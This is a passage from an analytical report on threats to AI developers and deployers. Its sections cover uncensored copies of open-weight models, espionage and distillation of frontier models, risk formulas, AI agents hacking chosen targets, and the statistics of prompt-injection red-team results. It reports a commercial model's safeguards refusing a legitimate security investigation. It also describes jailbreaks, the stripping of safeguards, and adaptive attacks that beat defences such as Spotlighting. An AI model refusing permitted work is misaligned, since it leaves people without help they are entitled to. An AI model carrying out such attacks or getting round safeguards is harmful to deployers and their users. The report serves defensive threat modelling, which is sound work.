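Offenders seem to choose a model for what it does and how easy it is to get. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, 37 of them for sexual role-play and ten for hacking or writing malicious code. The most common model was MythoMax, a little-known role-play model that 18 of the sites used. Its makers built it on Llama 2, so Meta's popularity may still have influenced what was available. In 85% of the malicious services, the model's advertised purpose matched the service. One site, Muah.AI, renamed its models, apparently to hide where they came from, so it can't have been relying on the original names to attract customers.

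Convenience also matters to people who write programs. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. Of these, 30% relied on a family called Dolphin, mainly because Ollama's library includes it and a programmer can install it with a single command. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the automated tool multiplied the supply of altered models.

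GPT-5 classified 25% of these applications as explicitly malicious. But Lin and colleagues examined 229 such applications by hand and found only 14 (6%) designed for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or stories. The studies covered different periods and defined malice differently, so the true share is uncertain. Lin and colleagues also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Some advertised tools that the sellers said ran on GPT-J, an old EleutherAI model that was never widely known.

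Criminals who want help with hacking may have more reason to follow famous releases because these are often the most capable. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. After the researchers removed its safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in a separate test. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were on Hugging Face by early October.

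It is hard to check which models offenders use, because often no company has logs of conversations with open-weight models. If an offender used a commercial chatbot, police can ask the company for the conversations, but if he ran a model at home, they may have to find and unlock his computer. Famous chatbots are therefore likely to be overrepresented in any list of known cases, including Tech Against Terrorism's record of more than 30 plots or attacks in which offenders got practical help from AI.

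Counts of altered models can't fill this gap because they measure interest and availability rather than harm. Many users have lawful reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, such as writing adult fiction or studying malware. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's security team asked a leading commercial model to analyse the attack. ThreatDown, a security vendor, reports that the model's safeguards blocked the request because they couldn't distinguish the investigators from attackers, so the team switched to an open-weight model.

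The counts can also miss serious harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, but Sokhansanj deliberately excluded image generators from the count. Among text models, the hundredth altered copy of Qwen adds much less danger than the first, because an offender needs only one that works.

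## Spying on and copying from the leading laboratories

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights, or parameters, of their best models secret. A competitor or government that wants one can try to steal the weights or the research behind them. It can also ask the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Unlike Anonymous Sudan, such attackers gain nothing from publicity, so most public information about their attacks comes from the laboratories and the US government, which choose what to disclose.

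### Spies and false job applicants

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a long *Financial Times* account, published on 24 November 2026, of espionage against big technology companies. Much of the account describes the companies' precautions. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch its own staff. Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

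There is much less public evidence of spying. Constantin lists three incidents: a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir, a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and an affair involving the chipmaker Nvidia. Only the bug was at an AI laboratory. In October, Sexton (2026) wrote in *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?*, a piece for a conservative commentary site, that OpenAI had found a spy at its office. That may be the same incident, and a partisan site is a weak source for it.

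Anthropic's hiring shows that it takes the threat seriously. It hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. But the whole company was growing quickly, so these figures don't show that spying increased at the same rate.

Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. It also warned that governments or competitors could pressure its employees. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings because investors can sue over an omission. Investors can also sue over a false statement, so Anthropic's claim that it has already been targeted deserves more weight than its warnings about what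 could happen.

An applicant who uses a false name may want a salary rather than secrets. In 2025 a US court sentenced a woman who had helped North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under stolen identities, largely to earn money for their government. Such workers may apply to any company that hires remote programmers, so some of Anthropic's false applicants may count toward F, the floor of untargeted attacks.

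### RAND's five levels

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often works for the US government, published a scale for ranking attackers who might steal a model's weights. It ranks them by the resources they can put into one operation. A laboratory reaches a security level when its defences would probably stop attackers at that level.

| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
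|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

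In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this rating to two unnamed people. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully" at level 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced government hackers. That admission is the best evidence of the three, because a company has little to gain from calling its own security inadequate.

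Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow research.

The ratings don't show how often states attack. A laboratory at level 3 may never have faced a level 4 operation, or may have lost its weights without noticing. The scale does show why a target's value matters so much to this kind of attacker. No government would spend $10 million to read the birdwatching club's emails, even though the club might not be able to stop an amateur.

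### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The developer writes questions that exercise a skill, such as programming, and saves the stronger model's answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Training then adjusts the weaker model's parameters to make

−log p(answer | question)

as small as possible on average, where p is the probability that the weaker model gives to the stronger model's answer. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, so that training rewards the better ones. The copier never obtains the original weights and usually gets only some of the original's abilities.

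Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies reach it through resellers who run large networks of fake accounts, some using keys stolen from other customers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it also accused Alibaba, in a letter to US senators that Reuters saw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers.

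| Accused company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April–5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba (September report) | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
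| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages for May to July assume that the campaigns ran for all three months, and the two Alibaba rows overlap. The number of accounts ranged from 273 in one ten-day Zhipu operation to almost 25,000 for Alibaba in the June letter. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access and collect the exchanges.

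All these attacks came from seven organisations. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so each account could have looked normal on its own. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, and that it traced some of them to particular researchers through request metadata.

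The totals probably overstate the copying. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude and passed off the answers as their models' work. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the rest would have been a way to sell Claude's answers. Better detection may also explain part of the rise since February.

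Other American developers have made similar complaints with fewer public details. According to Caixin Global (2026), OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek kept trying to distil its models, and that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Google has also published an account of attempts to distil its models.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), backed the accusations in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI), and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that these companies had allegedly copied. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which can't be right because Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. They also list one of OpenAI's open-weight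 models, which anyone may download.

### How the accused replied

Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to questions about the February accusation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions in June either. When the three agencies published their advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (2026).

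In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of copying US models to build its Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the claim as lacking any evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused the United States of a double standard. In September it called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

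US officials said that Kimi K3 had drawn on Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against the charge that Moonshot used them to improve a nearly finished model, which takes much less time. Anthropic had also first released Fable 5 on 9 June, before the government had it switched off.

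However, Anthropic's September report gives little support to the accusation about Fable. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos models, and it attributed the attempt to distill Fable to Zhipu. Its account of Moonshot's campaign concerns Opus, an older and less capable line.

Some American companies object to calling distillation theft. In July Nvidia published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development method with taking data without permission. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company had itself settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. These points give reason to doubt that the copying was wrong, but they aren't evidence against it having happened.

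### What laboratories gain by calling themselves targets

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, because only Anthropic has the full records of who used Claude. Anthropic also has reasons to publicise the figures. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in February it argued that Chinese progress did not prove the restrictions had failed, because much of that progress came from copying American models. Accusing others of copying Claude also suggests that Claude is worth copying. Security companies have a similar interest. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed theft, told the *Financial Times* that big technology companies are now targeted "in the same way" as countries.

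The agencies' advisory may not be independent confirmation. Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly backed the investigation, so the agencies may have relied partly on the laboratories' own records.

But publicity can also hurt the accuser. Osmonbekov (2026) described how Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba raised doubts about whether Anthropic could defend its lead, just as it was preparing to sell shares. A company that only wanted to impress investors might have kept quiet about a competitor copying its product through fake accounts. Anthropic probably does face large-scale copying, but its exact numbers and the share of Chinese progress it attributes to copying are less certain.

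### Fame or capability

For this group of attackers, the number of directed attacks depends on roughly three things:

D = N × k × w

Here N is the number of organisations that could use a leading model's secrets, k is the share of them that know of the laboratory, and w is the share of those aware of it that think an attack is worthwhile. Perhaps 20 organisations could make good use of these secrets, and their staff all read the same test results. Within days of an impressive release, k is close to 1, even if the public has never heard of the developer, so becoming a household name later barely raises k. For people who jailbreak chatbots for fun, by contrast, N is in the millions and k can keep rising for years.

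Anthropic's reports contain three comparisons between models in which the laboratory's name stayed the same. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, which it considered less well protected. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which is not open to the public.

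So capability, defences and access all affected what the copiers did while Anthropic's fame stayed constant. Fame may still have a separate effect, since all these models came from a famous company. The lack of attempts on Mythos is also only limited reassurance, because a thief who can't query a model has to go after its weights, and a successful theft might leave nothing for Anthropic to report.

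The copiers' other choices fit the same explanation. The US agencies allege that StepFun distilled GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, small models that are unlikely to be chosen for prestige. A well-known name does help a reseller that wants to collect customers' exchanges with a model, because customers ask for models they have heard of. MiniMax's alleged shell company offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

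Outside the AI industry, spies do attack obscure companies that have what they want. Anthropic describes an operator, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, who used Claude to steal from makers of drone components and spent days working out how one drone's vision system was built. The same operator broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi to reach particular guests.

The best test of whether fame or capability attracts copiers would be an unknown laboratory with a model as good as Claude. Such laboratories are rare, because a model that good soon makes its developer famous, as happened to DeepSeek in January 2025. But developers sometimes test new models under code names on websites where people compare models. If copiers targeted a strong model before anyone knew who had made it, its capability must have attracted them. If fame mattered, copiers would continue to target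 a famous laboratory after its models had fallen behind.

The laboratories are poorly placed to run these tests. An obscure one may have nobody looking for false accounts, so a lack of reports from it would be weak evidence that nobody is copying its models. A cloud company that hosts models from many developers could use the same method to look for copying of every model, then compare the results for well-known and obscure developers.

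## Threat models for large and small deployers

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want, how they could get it and how much harm they would do. The owner uses it to decide which defences to pay for. Anthropic has to plan for competitors with thousands of fake accounts, but a birdwatching club does not. If the club copied Anthropic's threat model, it would worry about foreign intelligence services and might overlook basic weaknesses, such as a server without a password.

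### Visibility as an input

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* describes a general method for assessing threats. Organisations rate each possible attacker's capability, intent and targeting. They then estimate how likely someone is to start an attack, and how likely the attack, once started, is to do harm.

In a threat model, a deployer's fame belongs under targeting. NIST reasons that adversaries who aren't actively targeting an organisation are "not expected to initiate threat events". That works for directed attacks, but a threat model that relied on it alone would omit untargeted ones. Elzer and colleagues' decoy servers received hundreds of requests a day even though nobody was targeting them.

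A foreign spy would almost certainly succeed against the birdwatching club but would almost certainly never try. One rule NIST permits for combining these two likelihoods is to take the higher one, which would make the spy one of the club's worst threats. Multiplying them is more sensible because it gives the spy a low overall likelihood.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a risk score for AI systems based on exposure, feasibility for the attacker, impact, the maturity of the defences and observability. Exposure here means how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system, so a famous chatbot and an unknown one could get the same score.

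Visibility can be a separate input if the owner makes one estimate for each motive:

successful attacks per year = F × p + N × k × w × q

A deployer can estimate the number of successful attacks per year as Fp + Nkwq. F is the number of untargeted attempts per year, and p is the chance that one succeeds. N is the number of people with the motive and the means to attack, k is the share of them who know of the deployer, w is the average number of attempts each of those people makes per year, and q is the chance that a directed attempt succeeds. Visibility mainly changes k, but it also raises w for people who want an audience, because a better-known victim is worth more to them. The deployer can then multiply the result by the harm from one success.

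### Three deployers compared

The table applies this approach to a frontier laboratory, a developer that releases open weights, and a hobbyist whose bot runs on a commercial model. The likelihoods are judgements, and the last column shows how much evidence supports each.

| Motive | Deployer | Likely? | What they want | Effort | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun or curiosity | Laboratory | Almost certain | To see the model break its rules | Minutes for most, months for a few | Strong: Inie and colleagues; Grosse and Ebert |
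| Fun or curiosity | Open-weight developer | Almost certain if the model is popular | A copy that never refuses | Minutes to download one, perhaps a day to make one | Strong on copies, weak on motives: 10a Labs |
| Fun or curiosity | Hobbyist | Occasional, mainly from the bot's own users | A silly answer | Minutes | Weak: Choi and colleagues |
| Reputation | Laboratory | Almost certain at each release | The first public jailbreak | Hours or days of skilled work | Strong: dated announcements for GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
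| Reputation | Open-weight developer | Likely for a major release | The first altered copy | A day or two | Moderate: Qwen3.8-27B, though the motive is a guess |
| Reputation | Hobbyist | Unlikely until the bot goes viral | A screenshot that strangers find funny | Minutes | A few similar cases, such as the Chevrolet dealership |
| Politics | Laboratory | Likely, especially during a controversy | An outage, or harm to an executive | From $100 for a rented attack to risking prison | Two detailed cases, both still allegations |
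| Politics | Open-weight developer | Possible if it becomes a national symbol | An outage of its own chatbot | The price of a hired botnet | Weak: nobody knows why attackers chose DeepSeek |
| Politics | Hobbyist | Unlikely unless the bot takes sides in a dispute | To expose or silence it | Minutes | Weak: *Ignore All Previous Instructions* |
| Money | Laboratory | Almost certain | Customers' keys and accounts, to resell access | Little per customer | Strong: Google Threat Intelligence Group; Cohen and Fogel |
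| Money | Open-weight developer | Likely | The model's name, as bait for malware | Little: a copied page and faked popularity | Moderate: HiddenLayer |
| Money | Hobbyist | Almost certain if the server is exposed | Keys, passwords and free computing | Seconds, or about a day for an AI agent | Strong on attempts, weaker on losses: Elzer and colleagues |
| Secrets | Laboratory | Almost certain for copying, likely for theft | The model's answers, weights and research | Millions of questions, or up to $1 billion on RAND's scale | Strong for copying, though mainly from the accusers; thin for spying |
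| Secrets | Open-weight developer | Likely before a release, less so afterwards | Unreleased models and users' data | Unknown | Little is public |
| Secrets | Hobbyist | Very unlikely, except as a route to someone else | Access to an employer or customer | As little as possible | Indirect: the hotel wifi break-ins that Anthropic describes |
| Grudge | Laboratory | Likely, with so many customers and former staff | Embarrassment or revenge | Minutes for a customer, perhaps months for an insider | Weak: single cases at other firms, such as DPD |
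| Grudge | Open-weight developer | Possible | Embarrassment or revenge | Unknown | Little is public |
| Grudge | Hobbyist | Possible, however obscure the bot is | To embarrass the owner or wreck the bot | Hours, helped by inside knowledge | None from decoys, which have no acquaintances |

A deployer's most frequent attackers may not deserve the largest share of its security budget. A laboratory will see far more people jailbreaking for fun than spies, but it can fix a jailbreak and can't recover weights that a spy has stolen. An open-weight developer can't recall its releases either, so it should test how dangerous a model is without safeguards before publishing it. A hobbyist should defend against thieves first, since a password on the server and a spending limit on the API key would stop much of what they do.

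### Inherited jailbreaks and inherited protection

A jailbreak written for a famous chatbot can work on every product that uses the same model. It only has to get past whatever the deployer has added, such as extra instructions or a filter. Shen et al. and Gasmi et al. disagree about how well jailbreaks transfer between models, but their disagreement doesn't affect products that share a model. A hobbyist's product is therefore exposed to the best jailbreaks written for that model, even if the people who wrote them have never heard of him.

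A published jailbreak affects a small deployer's bot only if someone tries it there, and publication gives strangers no new reason to do so. It mostly helps people who already know the bot but lack the skill to invent an attack. For example, a bored member of a birdwatching club could paste the jailbreak into the club's bot.

How much harm an attack causes depends on what the bot can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes a deployment by its model, prompt construction, data, tools, authority to act and human oversight, and notes that two deployments of the same model can differ greatly in security. A jailbreak of the club's bot is embarrassing at worst if the bot only answers questions about herons, but it could cost the club its savings if the bot can also read and send the treasurer's email.

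Small deployers can also inherit protection from the developer of the model they use. NIST uses the term "security control inheritance" when a system is protected by controls that someone else builds and monitors. When a developer retrains its model to resist a jailbreak, a hobbyist who rents that model may get the improvement without doing anything. The developer also sees traffic from many customers, so it could notice an attack that hits hundreds of small bots, even if each bot's owner sees it only once.

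This protection may reach the hobbyist late. Suppose a developer fixes its own chatbot three days after a jailbreak appears, but the hobbyist has set his bot to use a specific version of the model and switches to the new one 60 days later. His bot is vulnerable for 63 days, compared with three for the developer's. If he runs a downloaded open-weight model, he gets no fix until he installs one, and Xu and colleagues found that owners of open Ollama servers rarely install fixes.

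Developers also look for requests that would be harmful in any deployment, such as asking how to make a weapon. They can't know that the club's membership list is private, so he must protect it himself. Their monitoring could even lead them to close his account, because strangers' forbidden requests arrive under his key. Something similar happened to Irarrázaval when Google suspended his assistant's email account.

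Small firms are also exposed to criminals who use a famous developer's name. Gibson (2026) reports in *Massive surge in malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services* that the security company Kaspersky detected more than 33,300 attacks on small and medium-sized businesses between January and April 2026 in which malicious or unwanted software was disguised as a popular AI service. That was almost five times as many as a year earlier. Part of the increase may reflect more businesses looking for AI software.

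### Events that raise visibility

A threat model that assumes a deployer's visibility is fixed can become wrong overnight. Suppose a bot receives ten directed attack attempts in a quiet year and 4,000 in a year when it goes viral, and the chance of going viral in a given year is 1%. The average is about 50 attempts a year, but no actual year would look like that, so the owner needs separate plans for ten attempts and for 4,000.

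| Event | Whom it attracts | Example | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launch | Jailbreakers racing to be first, and copiers if the model is good | Someone posted a jailbreak of GPT-4o within about four hours | Red-teaming beforehand, staff on duty that day, and a quick way to change filters or return to an older version |
| A viral post | People joining in a joke, and thieves who can use the project's name | The Chevrolet dealership's chatbot; OpenClaw | Limits on requests and spending, an off switch, and control of old and similar account names |
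| A controversy | Political attackers | The ChatGPT outage a month after war began in Gaza | DDoS protection, security for executives, and as few staff addresses online as possible |
| A prize | People who like puzzles | HackMyClaw | A separate copy with a worthless secret, its own email account, and a warning to the email provider |

The owner can prepare for a launch or a prize in the preceding weeks because the date is known. Viral posts and controversies usually come without warning, so the owner has to be prepared for them all the time.

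A monthly spending limit keeps the bill small but lets anyone who sends enough emails switch the assistant off. At five cents an email, a limit of $20 would have stopped Irarrázaval's assistant after 400 emails, or about seven hours at the average rate of the first three days. A limit per sender would help, though one person can use many addresses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also lists floods of calls to expensive tools as a threat, so an agent that can make paid searches or generate videos needs a separate limit on those.

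The owner should also decide in advance what the system may do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC warned against giving agents overly broad access to data, tools and other systems. Access that seems harmless when three friends use a bot may be dangerous when 100,000 strangers do, and the owner may not be awake to restrict it when they arrive.

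Outside help may not be available at short notice either. In *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, Hogg (2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and that the response firms he called were at capacity. This is one person's experience, but a small company without an agreement with such a firm could have to wait for help.

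### Whether AI agents can single out obscure targets

AI agents have made it easier to attack everyone, so even obscure organisations face more untargeted attacks. Singling out one of them takes more work because the attacker must adapt to that victim. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that the human effort involved had forced attackers to choose between attacking many victims and tailoring attacks to each one, and that language models would let them do both.

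Carlini and colleagues tested part of this idea on about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were correct. A conventional program found just over 300, with just under 70% correct. The model could also find secrets that no simple search would catch, such as an executive's affair. Processing the emails cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. At that price, a blackmailer who had broken into an email account could search it for secrets even if he had never heard of its owner.

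Breaking in has also become easier. In November 2026 the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These frameworks connect an AI model to hacking tools, and the model runs the tools and uses the results to select the next step. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) lists the agent's advantages over a human attacker: it can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes, tries every password and entry point it finds, and learns from error messages.

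The clearest example of a directed attack is one on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, described by CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the way the organisation's system handled database queries. This shows how little work attacking a chosen target now takes, but not how many obscure targets people choose, since the attacker still had to choose this victim and medical records are valuable.

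KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The UK AI Security Institute built the network without deliberately including a way in. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and their developers will not be able to block the people using them.

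An attack that costs $168 would lose money for a thief who can resell a hobbyist's key for only $30. The price matters less to a club's disgruntled former treasurer, who isn't trying to make a profit. Until recently, he would have needed years of practice or a hired criminal to carry out the attack. Agents may therefore most increase the danger from people who already know an obscure deployer, since its obscurity never kept them away.

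There is also substantial evidence against a wave of such attacks. The simulated network had no defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's warning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. In the real attacks, agents exploited known weaknesses such as default passwords and keys left in public code, and Martin reports the NCSC's view that their tools offered nothing the typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but this doesn't help a hobbyist who keeps no logs.

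Much of the activity is still untargeted. Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks* describes an evaluation in which one of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets before it found and broke into one. It got in because the application was weak, regardless of who owned it. *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026) says that in the October campaign against online shops, the agents installed tools that would let them return later, apparently to steal customers' card details, which are worth the same whether or not the shop is famous.

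The trend is also recent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements cover different things, and neither separates attacks on chosen victims from attacks on whoever was vulnerable.

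Withdrawing the tools will not reverse the trend, because criminals can keep copies. The NCSC's main example is ARTEX, which its author released in July 2026 and withdrew in October. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoys for AI attackers, used a saved copy of ARTEX.

### Staying obscure as a defence

Obscurity protects a deployer from some attackers without the deployer spending anything. People who want an audience have no reason to attack an unknown bot, and political attackers can't object to a company they have never heard of. Staying out of search engines for internet-connected devices also reduces malicious traffic, as Izhikevich and colleagues found with web servers.

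The argument against relying on obscurity is that the owner doesn't control it. One customer's screenshot made a Chevrolet dealership famous in an afternoon. Obscurity also doesn't deter AI agents, which, as Outpost24 points out, can test a forgotten server that was once not worth an attacker's time.

A less obvious cost is the loss of outsiders who would report flaws, as Wiz did for DeepSeek. To see how this loss weighs against the benefit, let criminals find a particular flaw at an average rate of a times a year and friendly researchers at a rate of r. If the owner repairs it as soon as a researcher reports it, and never finds it himself, the chance that criminals have got there first by time t is

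a / (a + r) × (1 − e^(−(a + r)t))

Suppose an obscure system has a = 2 and r = 0, and fame would raise these to 6 and 12. The probability that criminals have exploited the system after one month is 15% if it is obscure and 26% if it is famous. After a year, it is 86% if obscure and 33% if famous. With these invented rates, obscurity is safer for about the first ten weeks and more dangerous after that, so it suits a weekend experiment better than a server left running for years.

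Real rates could favour either side, and nobody seems to have measured them for AI deployers. Sridhar and Ng found that a company's brand made little difference to how many valid reports its bug bounty programme received, so inviting reports may matter more than being well known. Those companies paid for reports, which a hobbyist probably can't do, but he can publish a contact address so that someone who happens to find a flaw knows whom to tell.

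The hobbyist can also look for some of the weaknesses himself. Developers built many attack frameworks for red-teaming, and the weaknesses these tools find are mostly old and easy to fix. If his hosting company allows it, he can run one against his own server and fix what it finds without anyone else learning that the server exists.

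## What a red-team result at one deployer says about another

About 2,000 people attacked Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant, and none of them got its secret. A birdwatching club might take this as proof that its own assistant would be safe on the same model, and a laboratory might cite it as evidence that its model resists prompt injection. Both would be applying a result from one group of attackers to another. This is possible, but it takes several steps and information that red-team reports rarely contain.

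### What zero successes can show

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects another. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula limits how high p could be after a test with no successes. By convention, the limit is the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no success at all. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly

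p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 6,000 attempts that Willison reported, the limit is 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate were 0.05%, another 6,000 emails would have a 95% chance of getting the secret out.

The emails weren't independent either, since some people sent many variations of one idea and the assistant came to suspect that the emails were part of an exercise. If the 2,000 people each count as one independent trial, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15% per person. If only the first 500 or so emails count, those before the assistant recorded its suspicion, the limit is 0.6% per email.

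A laboratory's own finding of zero successful attacks also needs an upper limit. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios the company tested. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is 3/129, so attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

The first formula can also exaggerate the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by Gray Swan, a security firm, in which a single strong attack got through 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in 38% of cases after ten tries and 99% after 100. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so an attacker who had failed 50 times was likely to be facing a hard one. Whenever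 p varies between targets, using the average p in the formula overestimates the chance that repeated attacks on one target will succeed at least once.

### Why the attacker mix matters

Suppose that casual attempts never succeed and skilled ones succeed once in 1,000. If 1% of 6,000 attempts are skilled, there are 60 skilled attempts, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 6%

If half are skilled, there are 3,000 of them, and the chance is

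1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The model, its instructions and the number of emails are the same in both cases. A deployer who saw the first crowd fail would probably think the assistant was secure, but the second crowd would probably have extracted the secret.

Nobody knows which of these crowds Irarrázaval's was more like. If only 60 of his emails were skilled attempts, the upper limit on their success rate is 3/60, or 5%. That is a hundred times the limit for the whole crowd, and it is more relevant to anyone expecting skilled attackers.

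Real defences show differences at least as large. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, Spotlighting, marks text from outside sources, such as emails, and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. A fixed set of attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, while a program that kept revising its attacks beat it more than 95% of the time.

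### Who enters public contests

Public contests provide most of the open data on how crowds attack AI systems. Contest entrants are far more persistent than the people who emailed Irarrázaval's assistant.

| Contest | People | Attempts per person | Prizes | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackMyClaw, 2026 | About 2,000 | 3 | $1,000 | None of 6,000 |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase, 2024–25 | 621 | 597 | $10,000 | About 3,000 of 370,724 (0.8%) |
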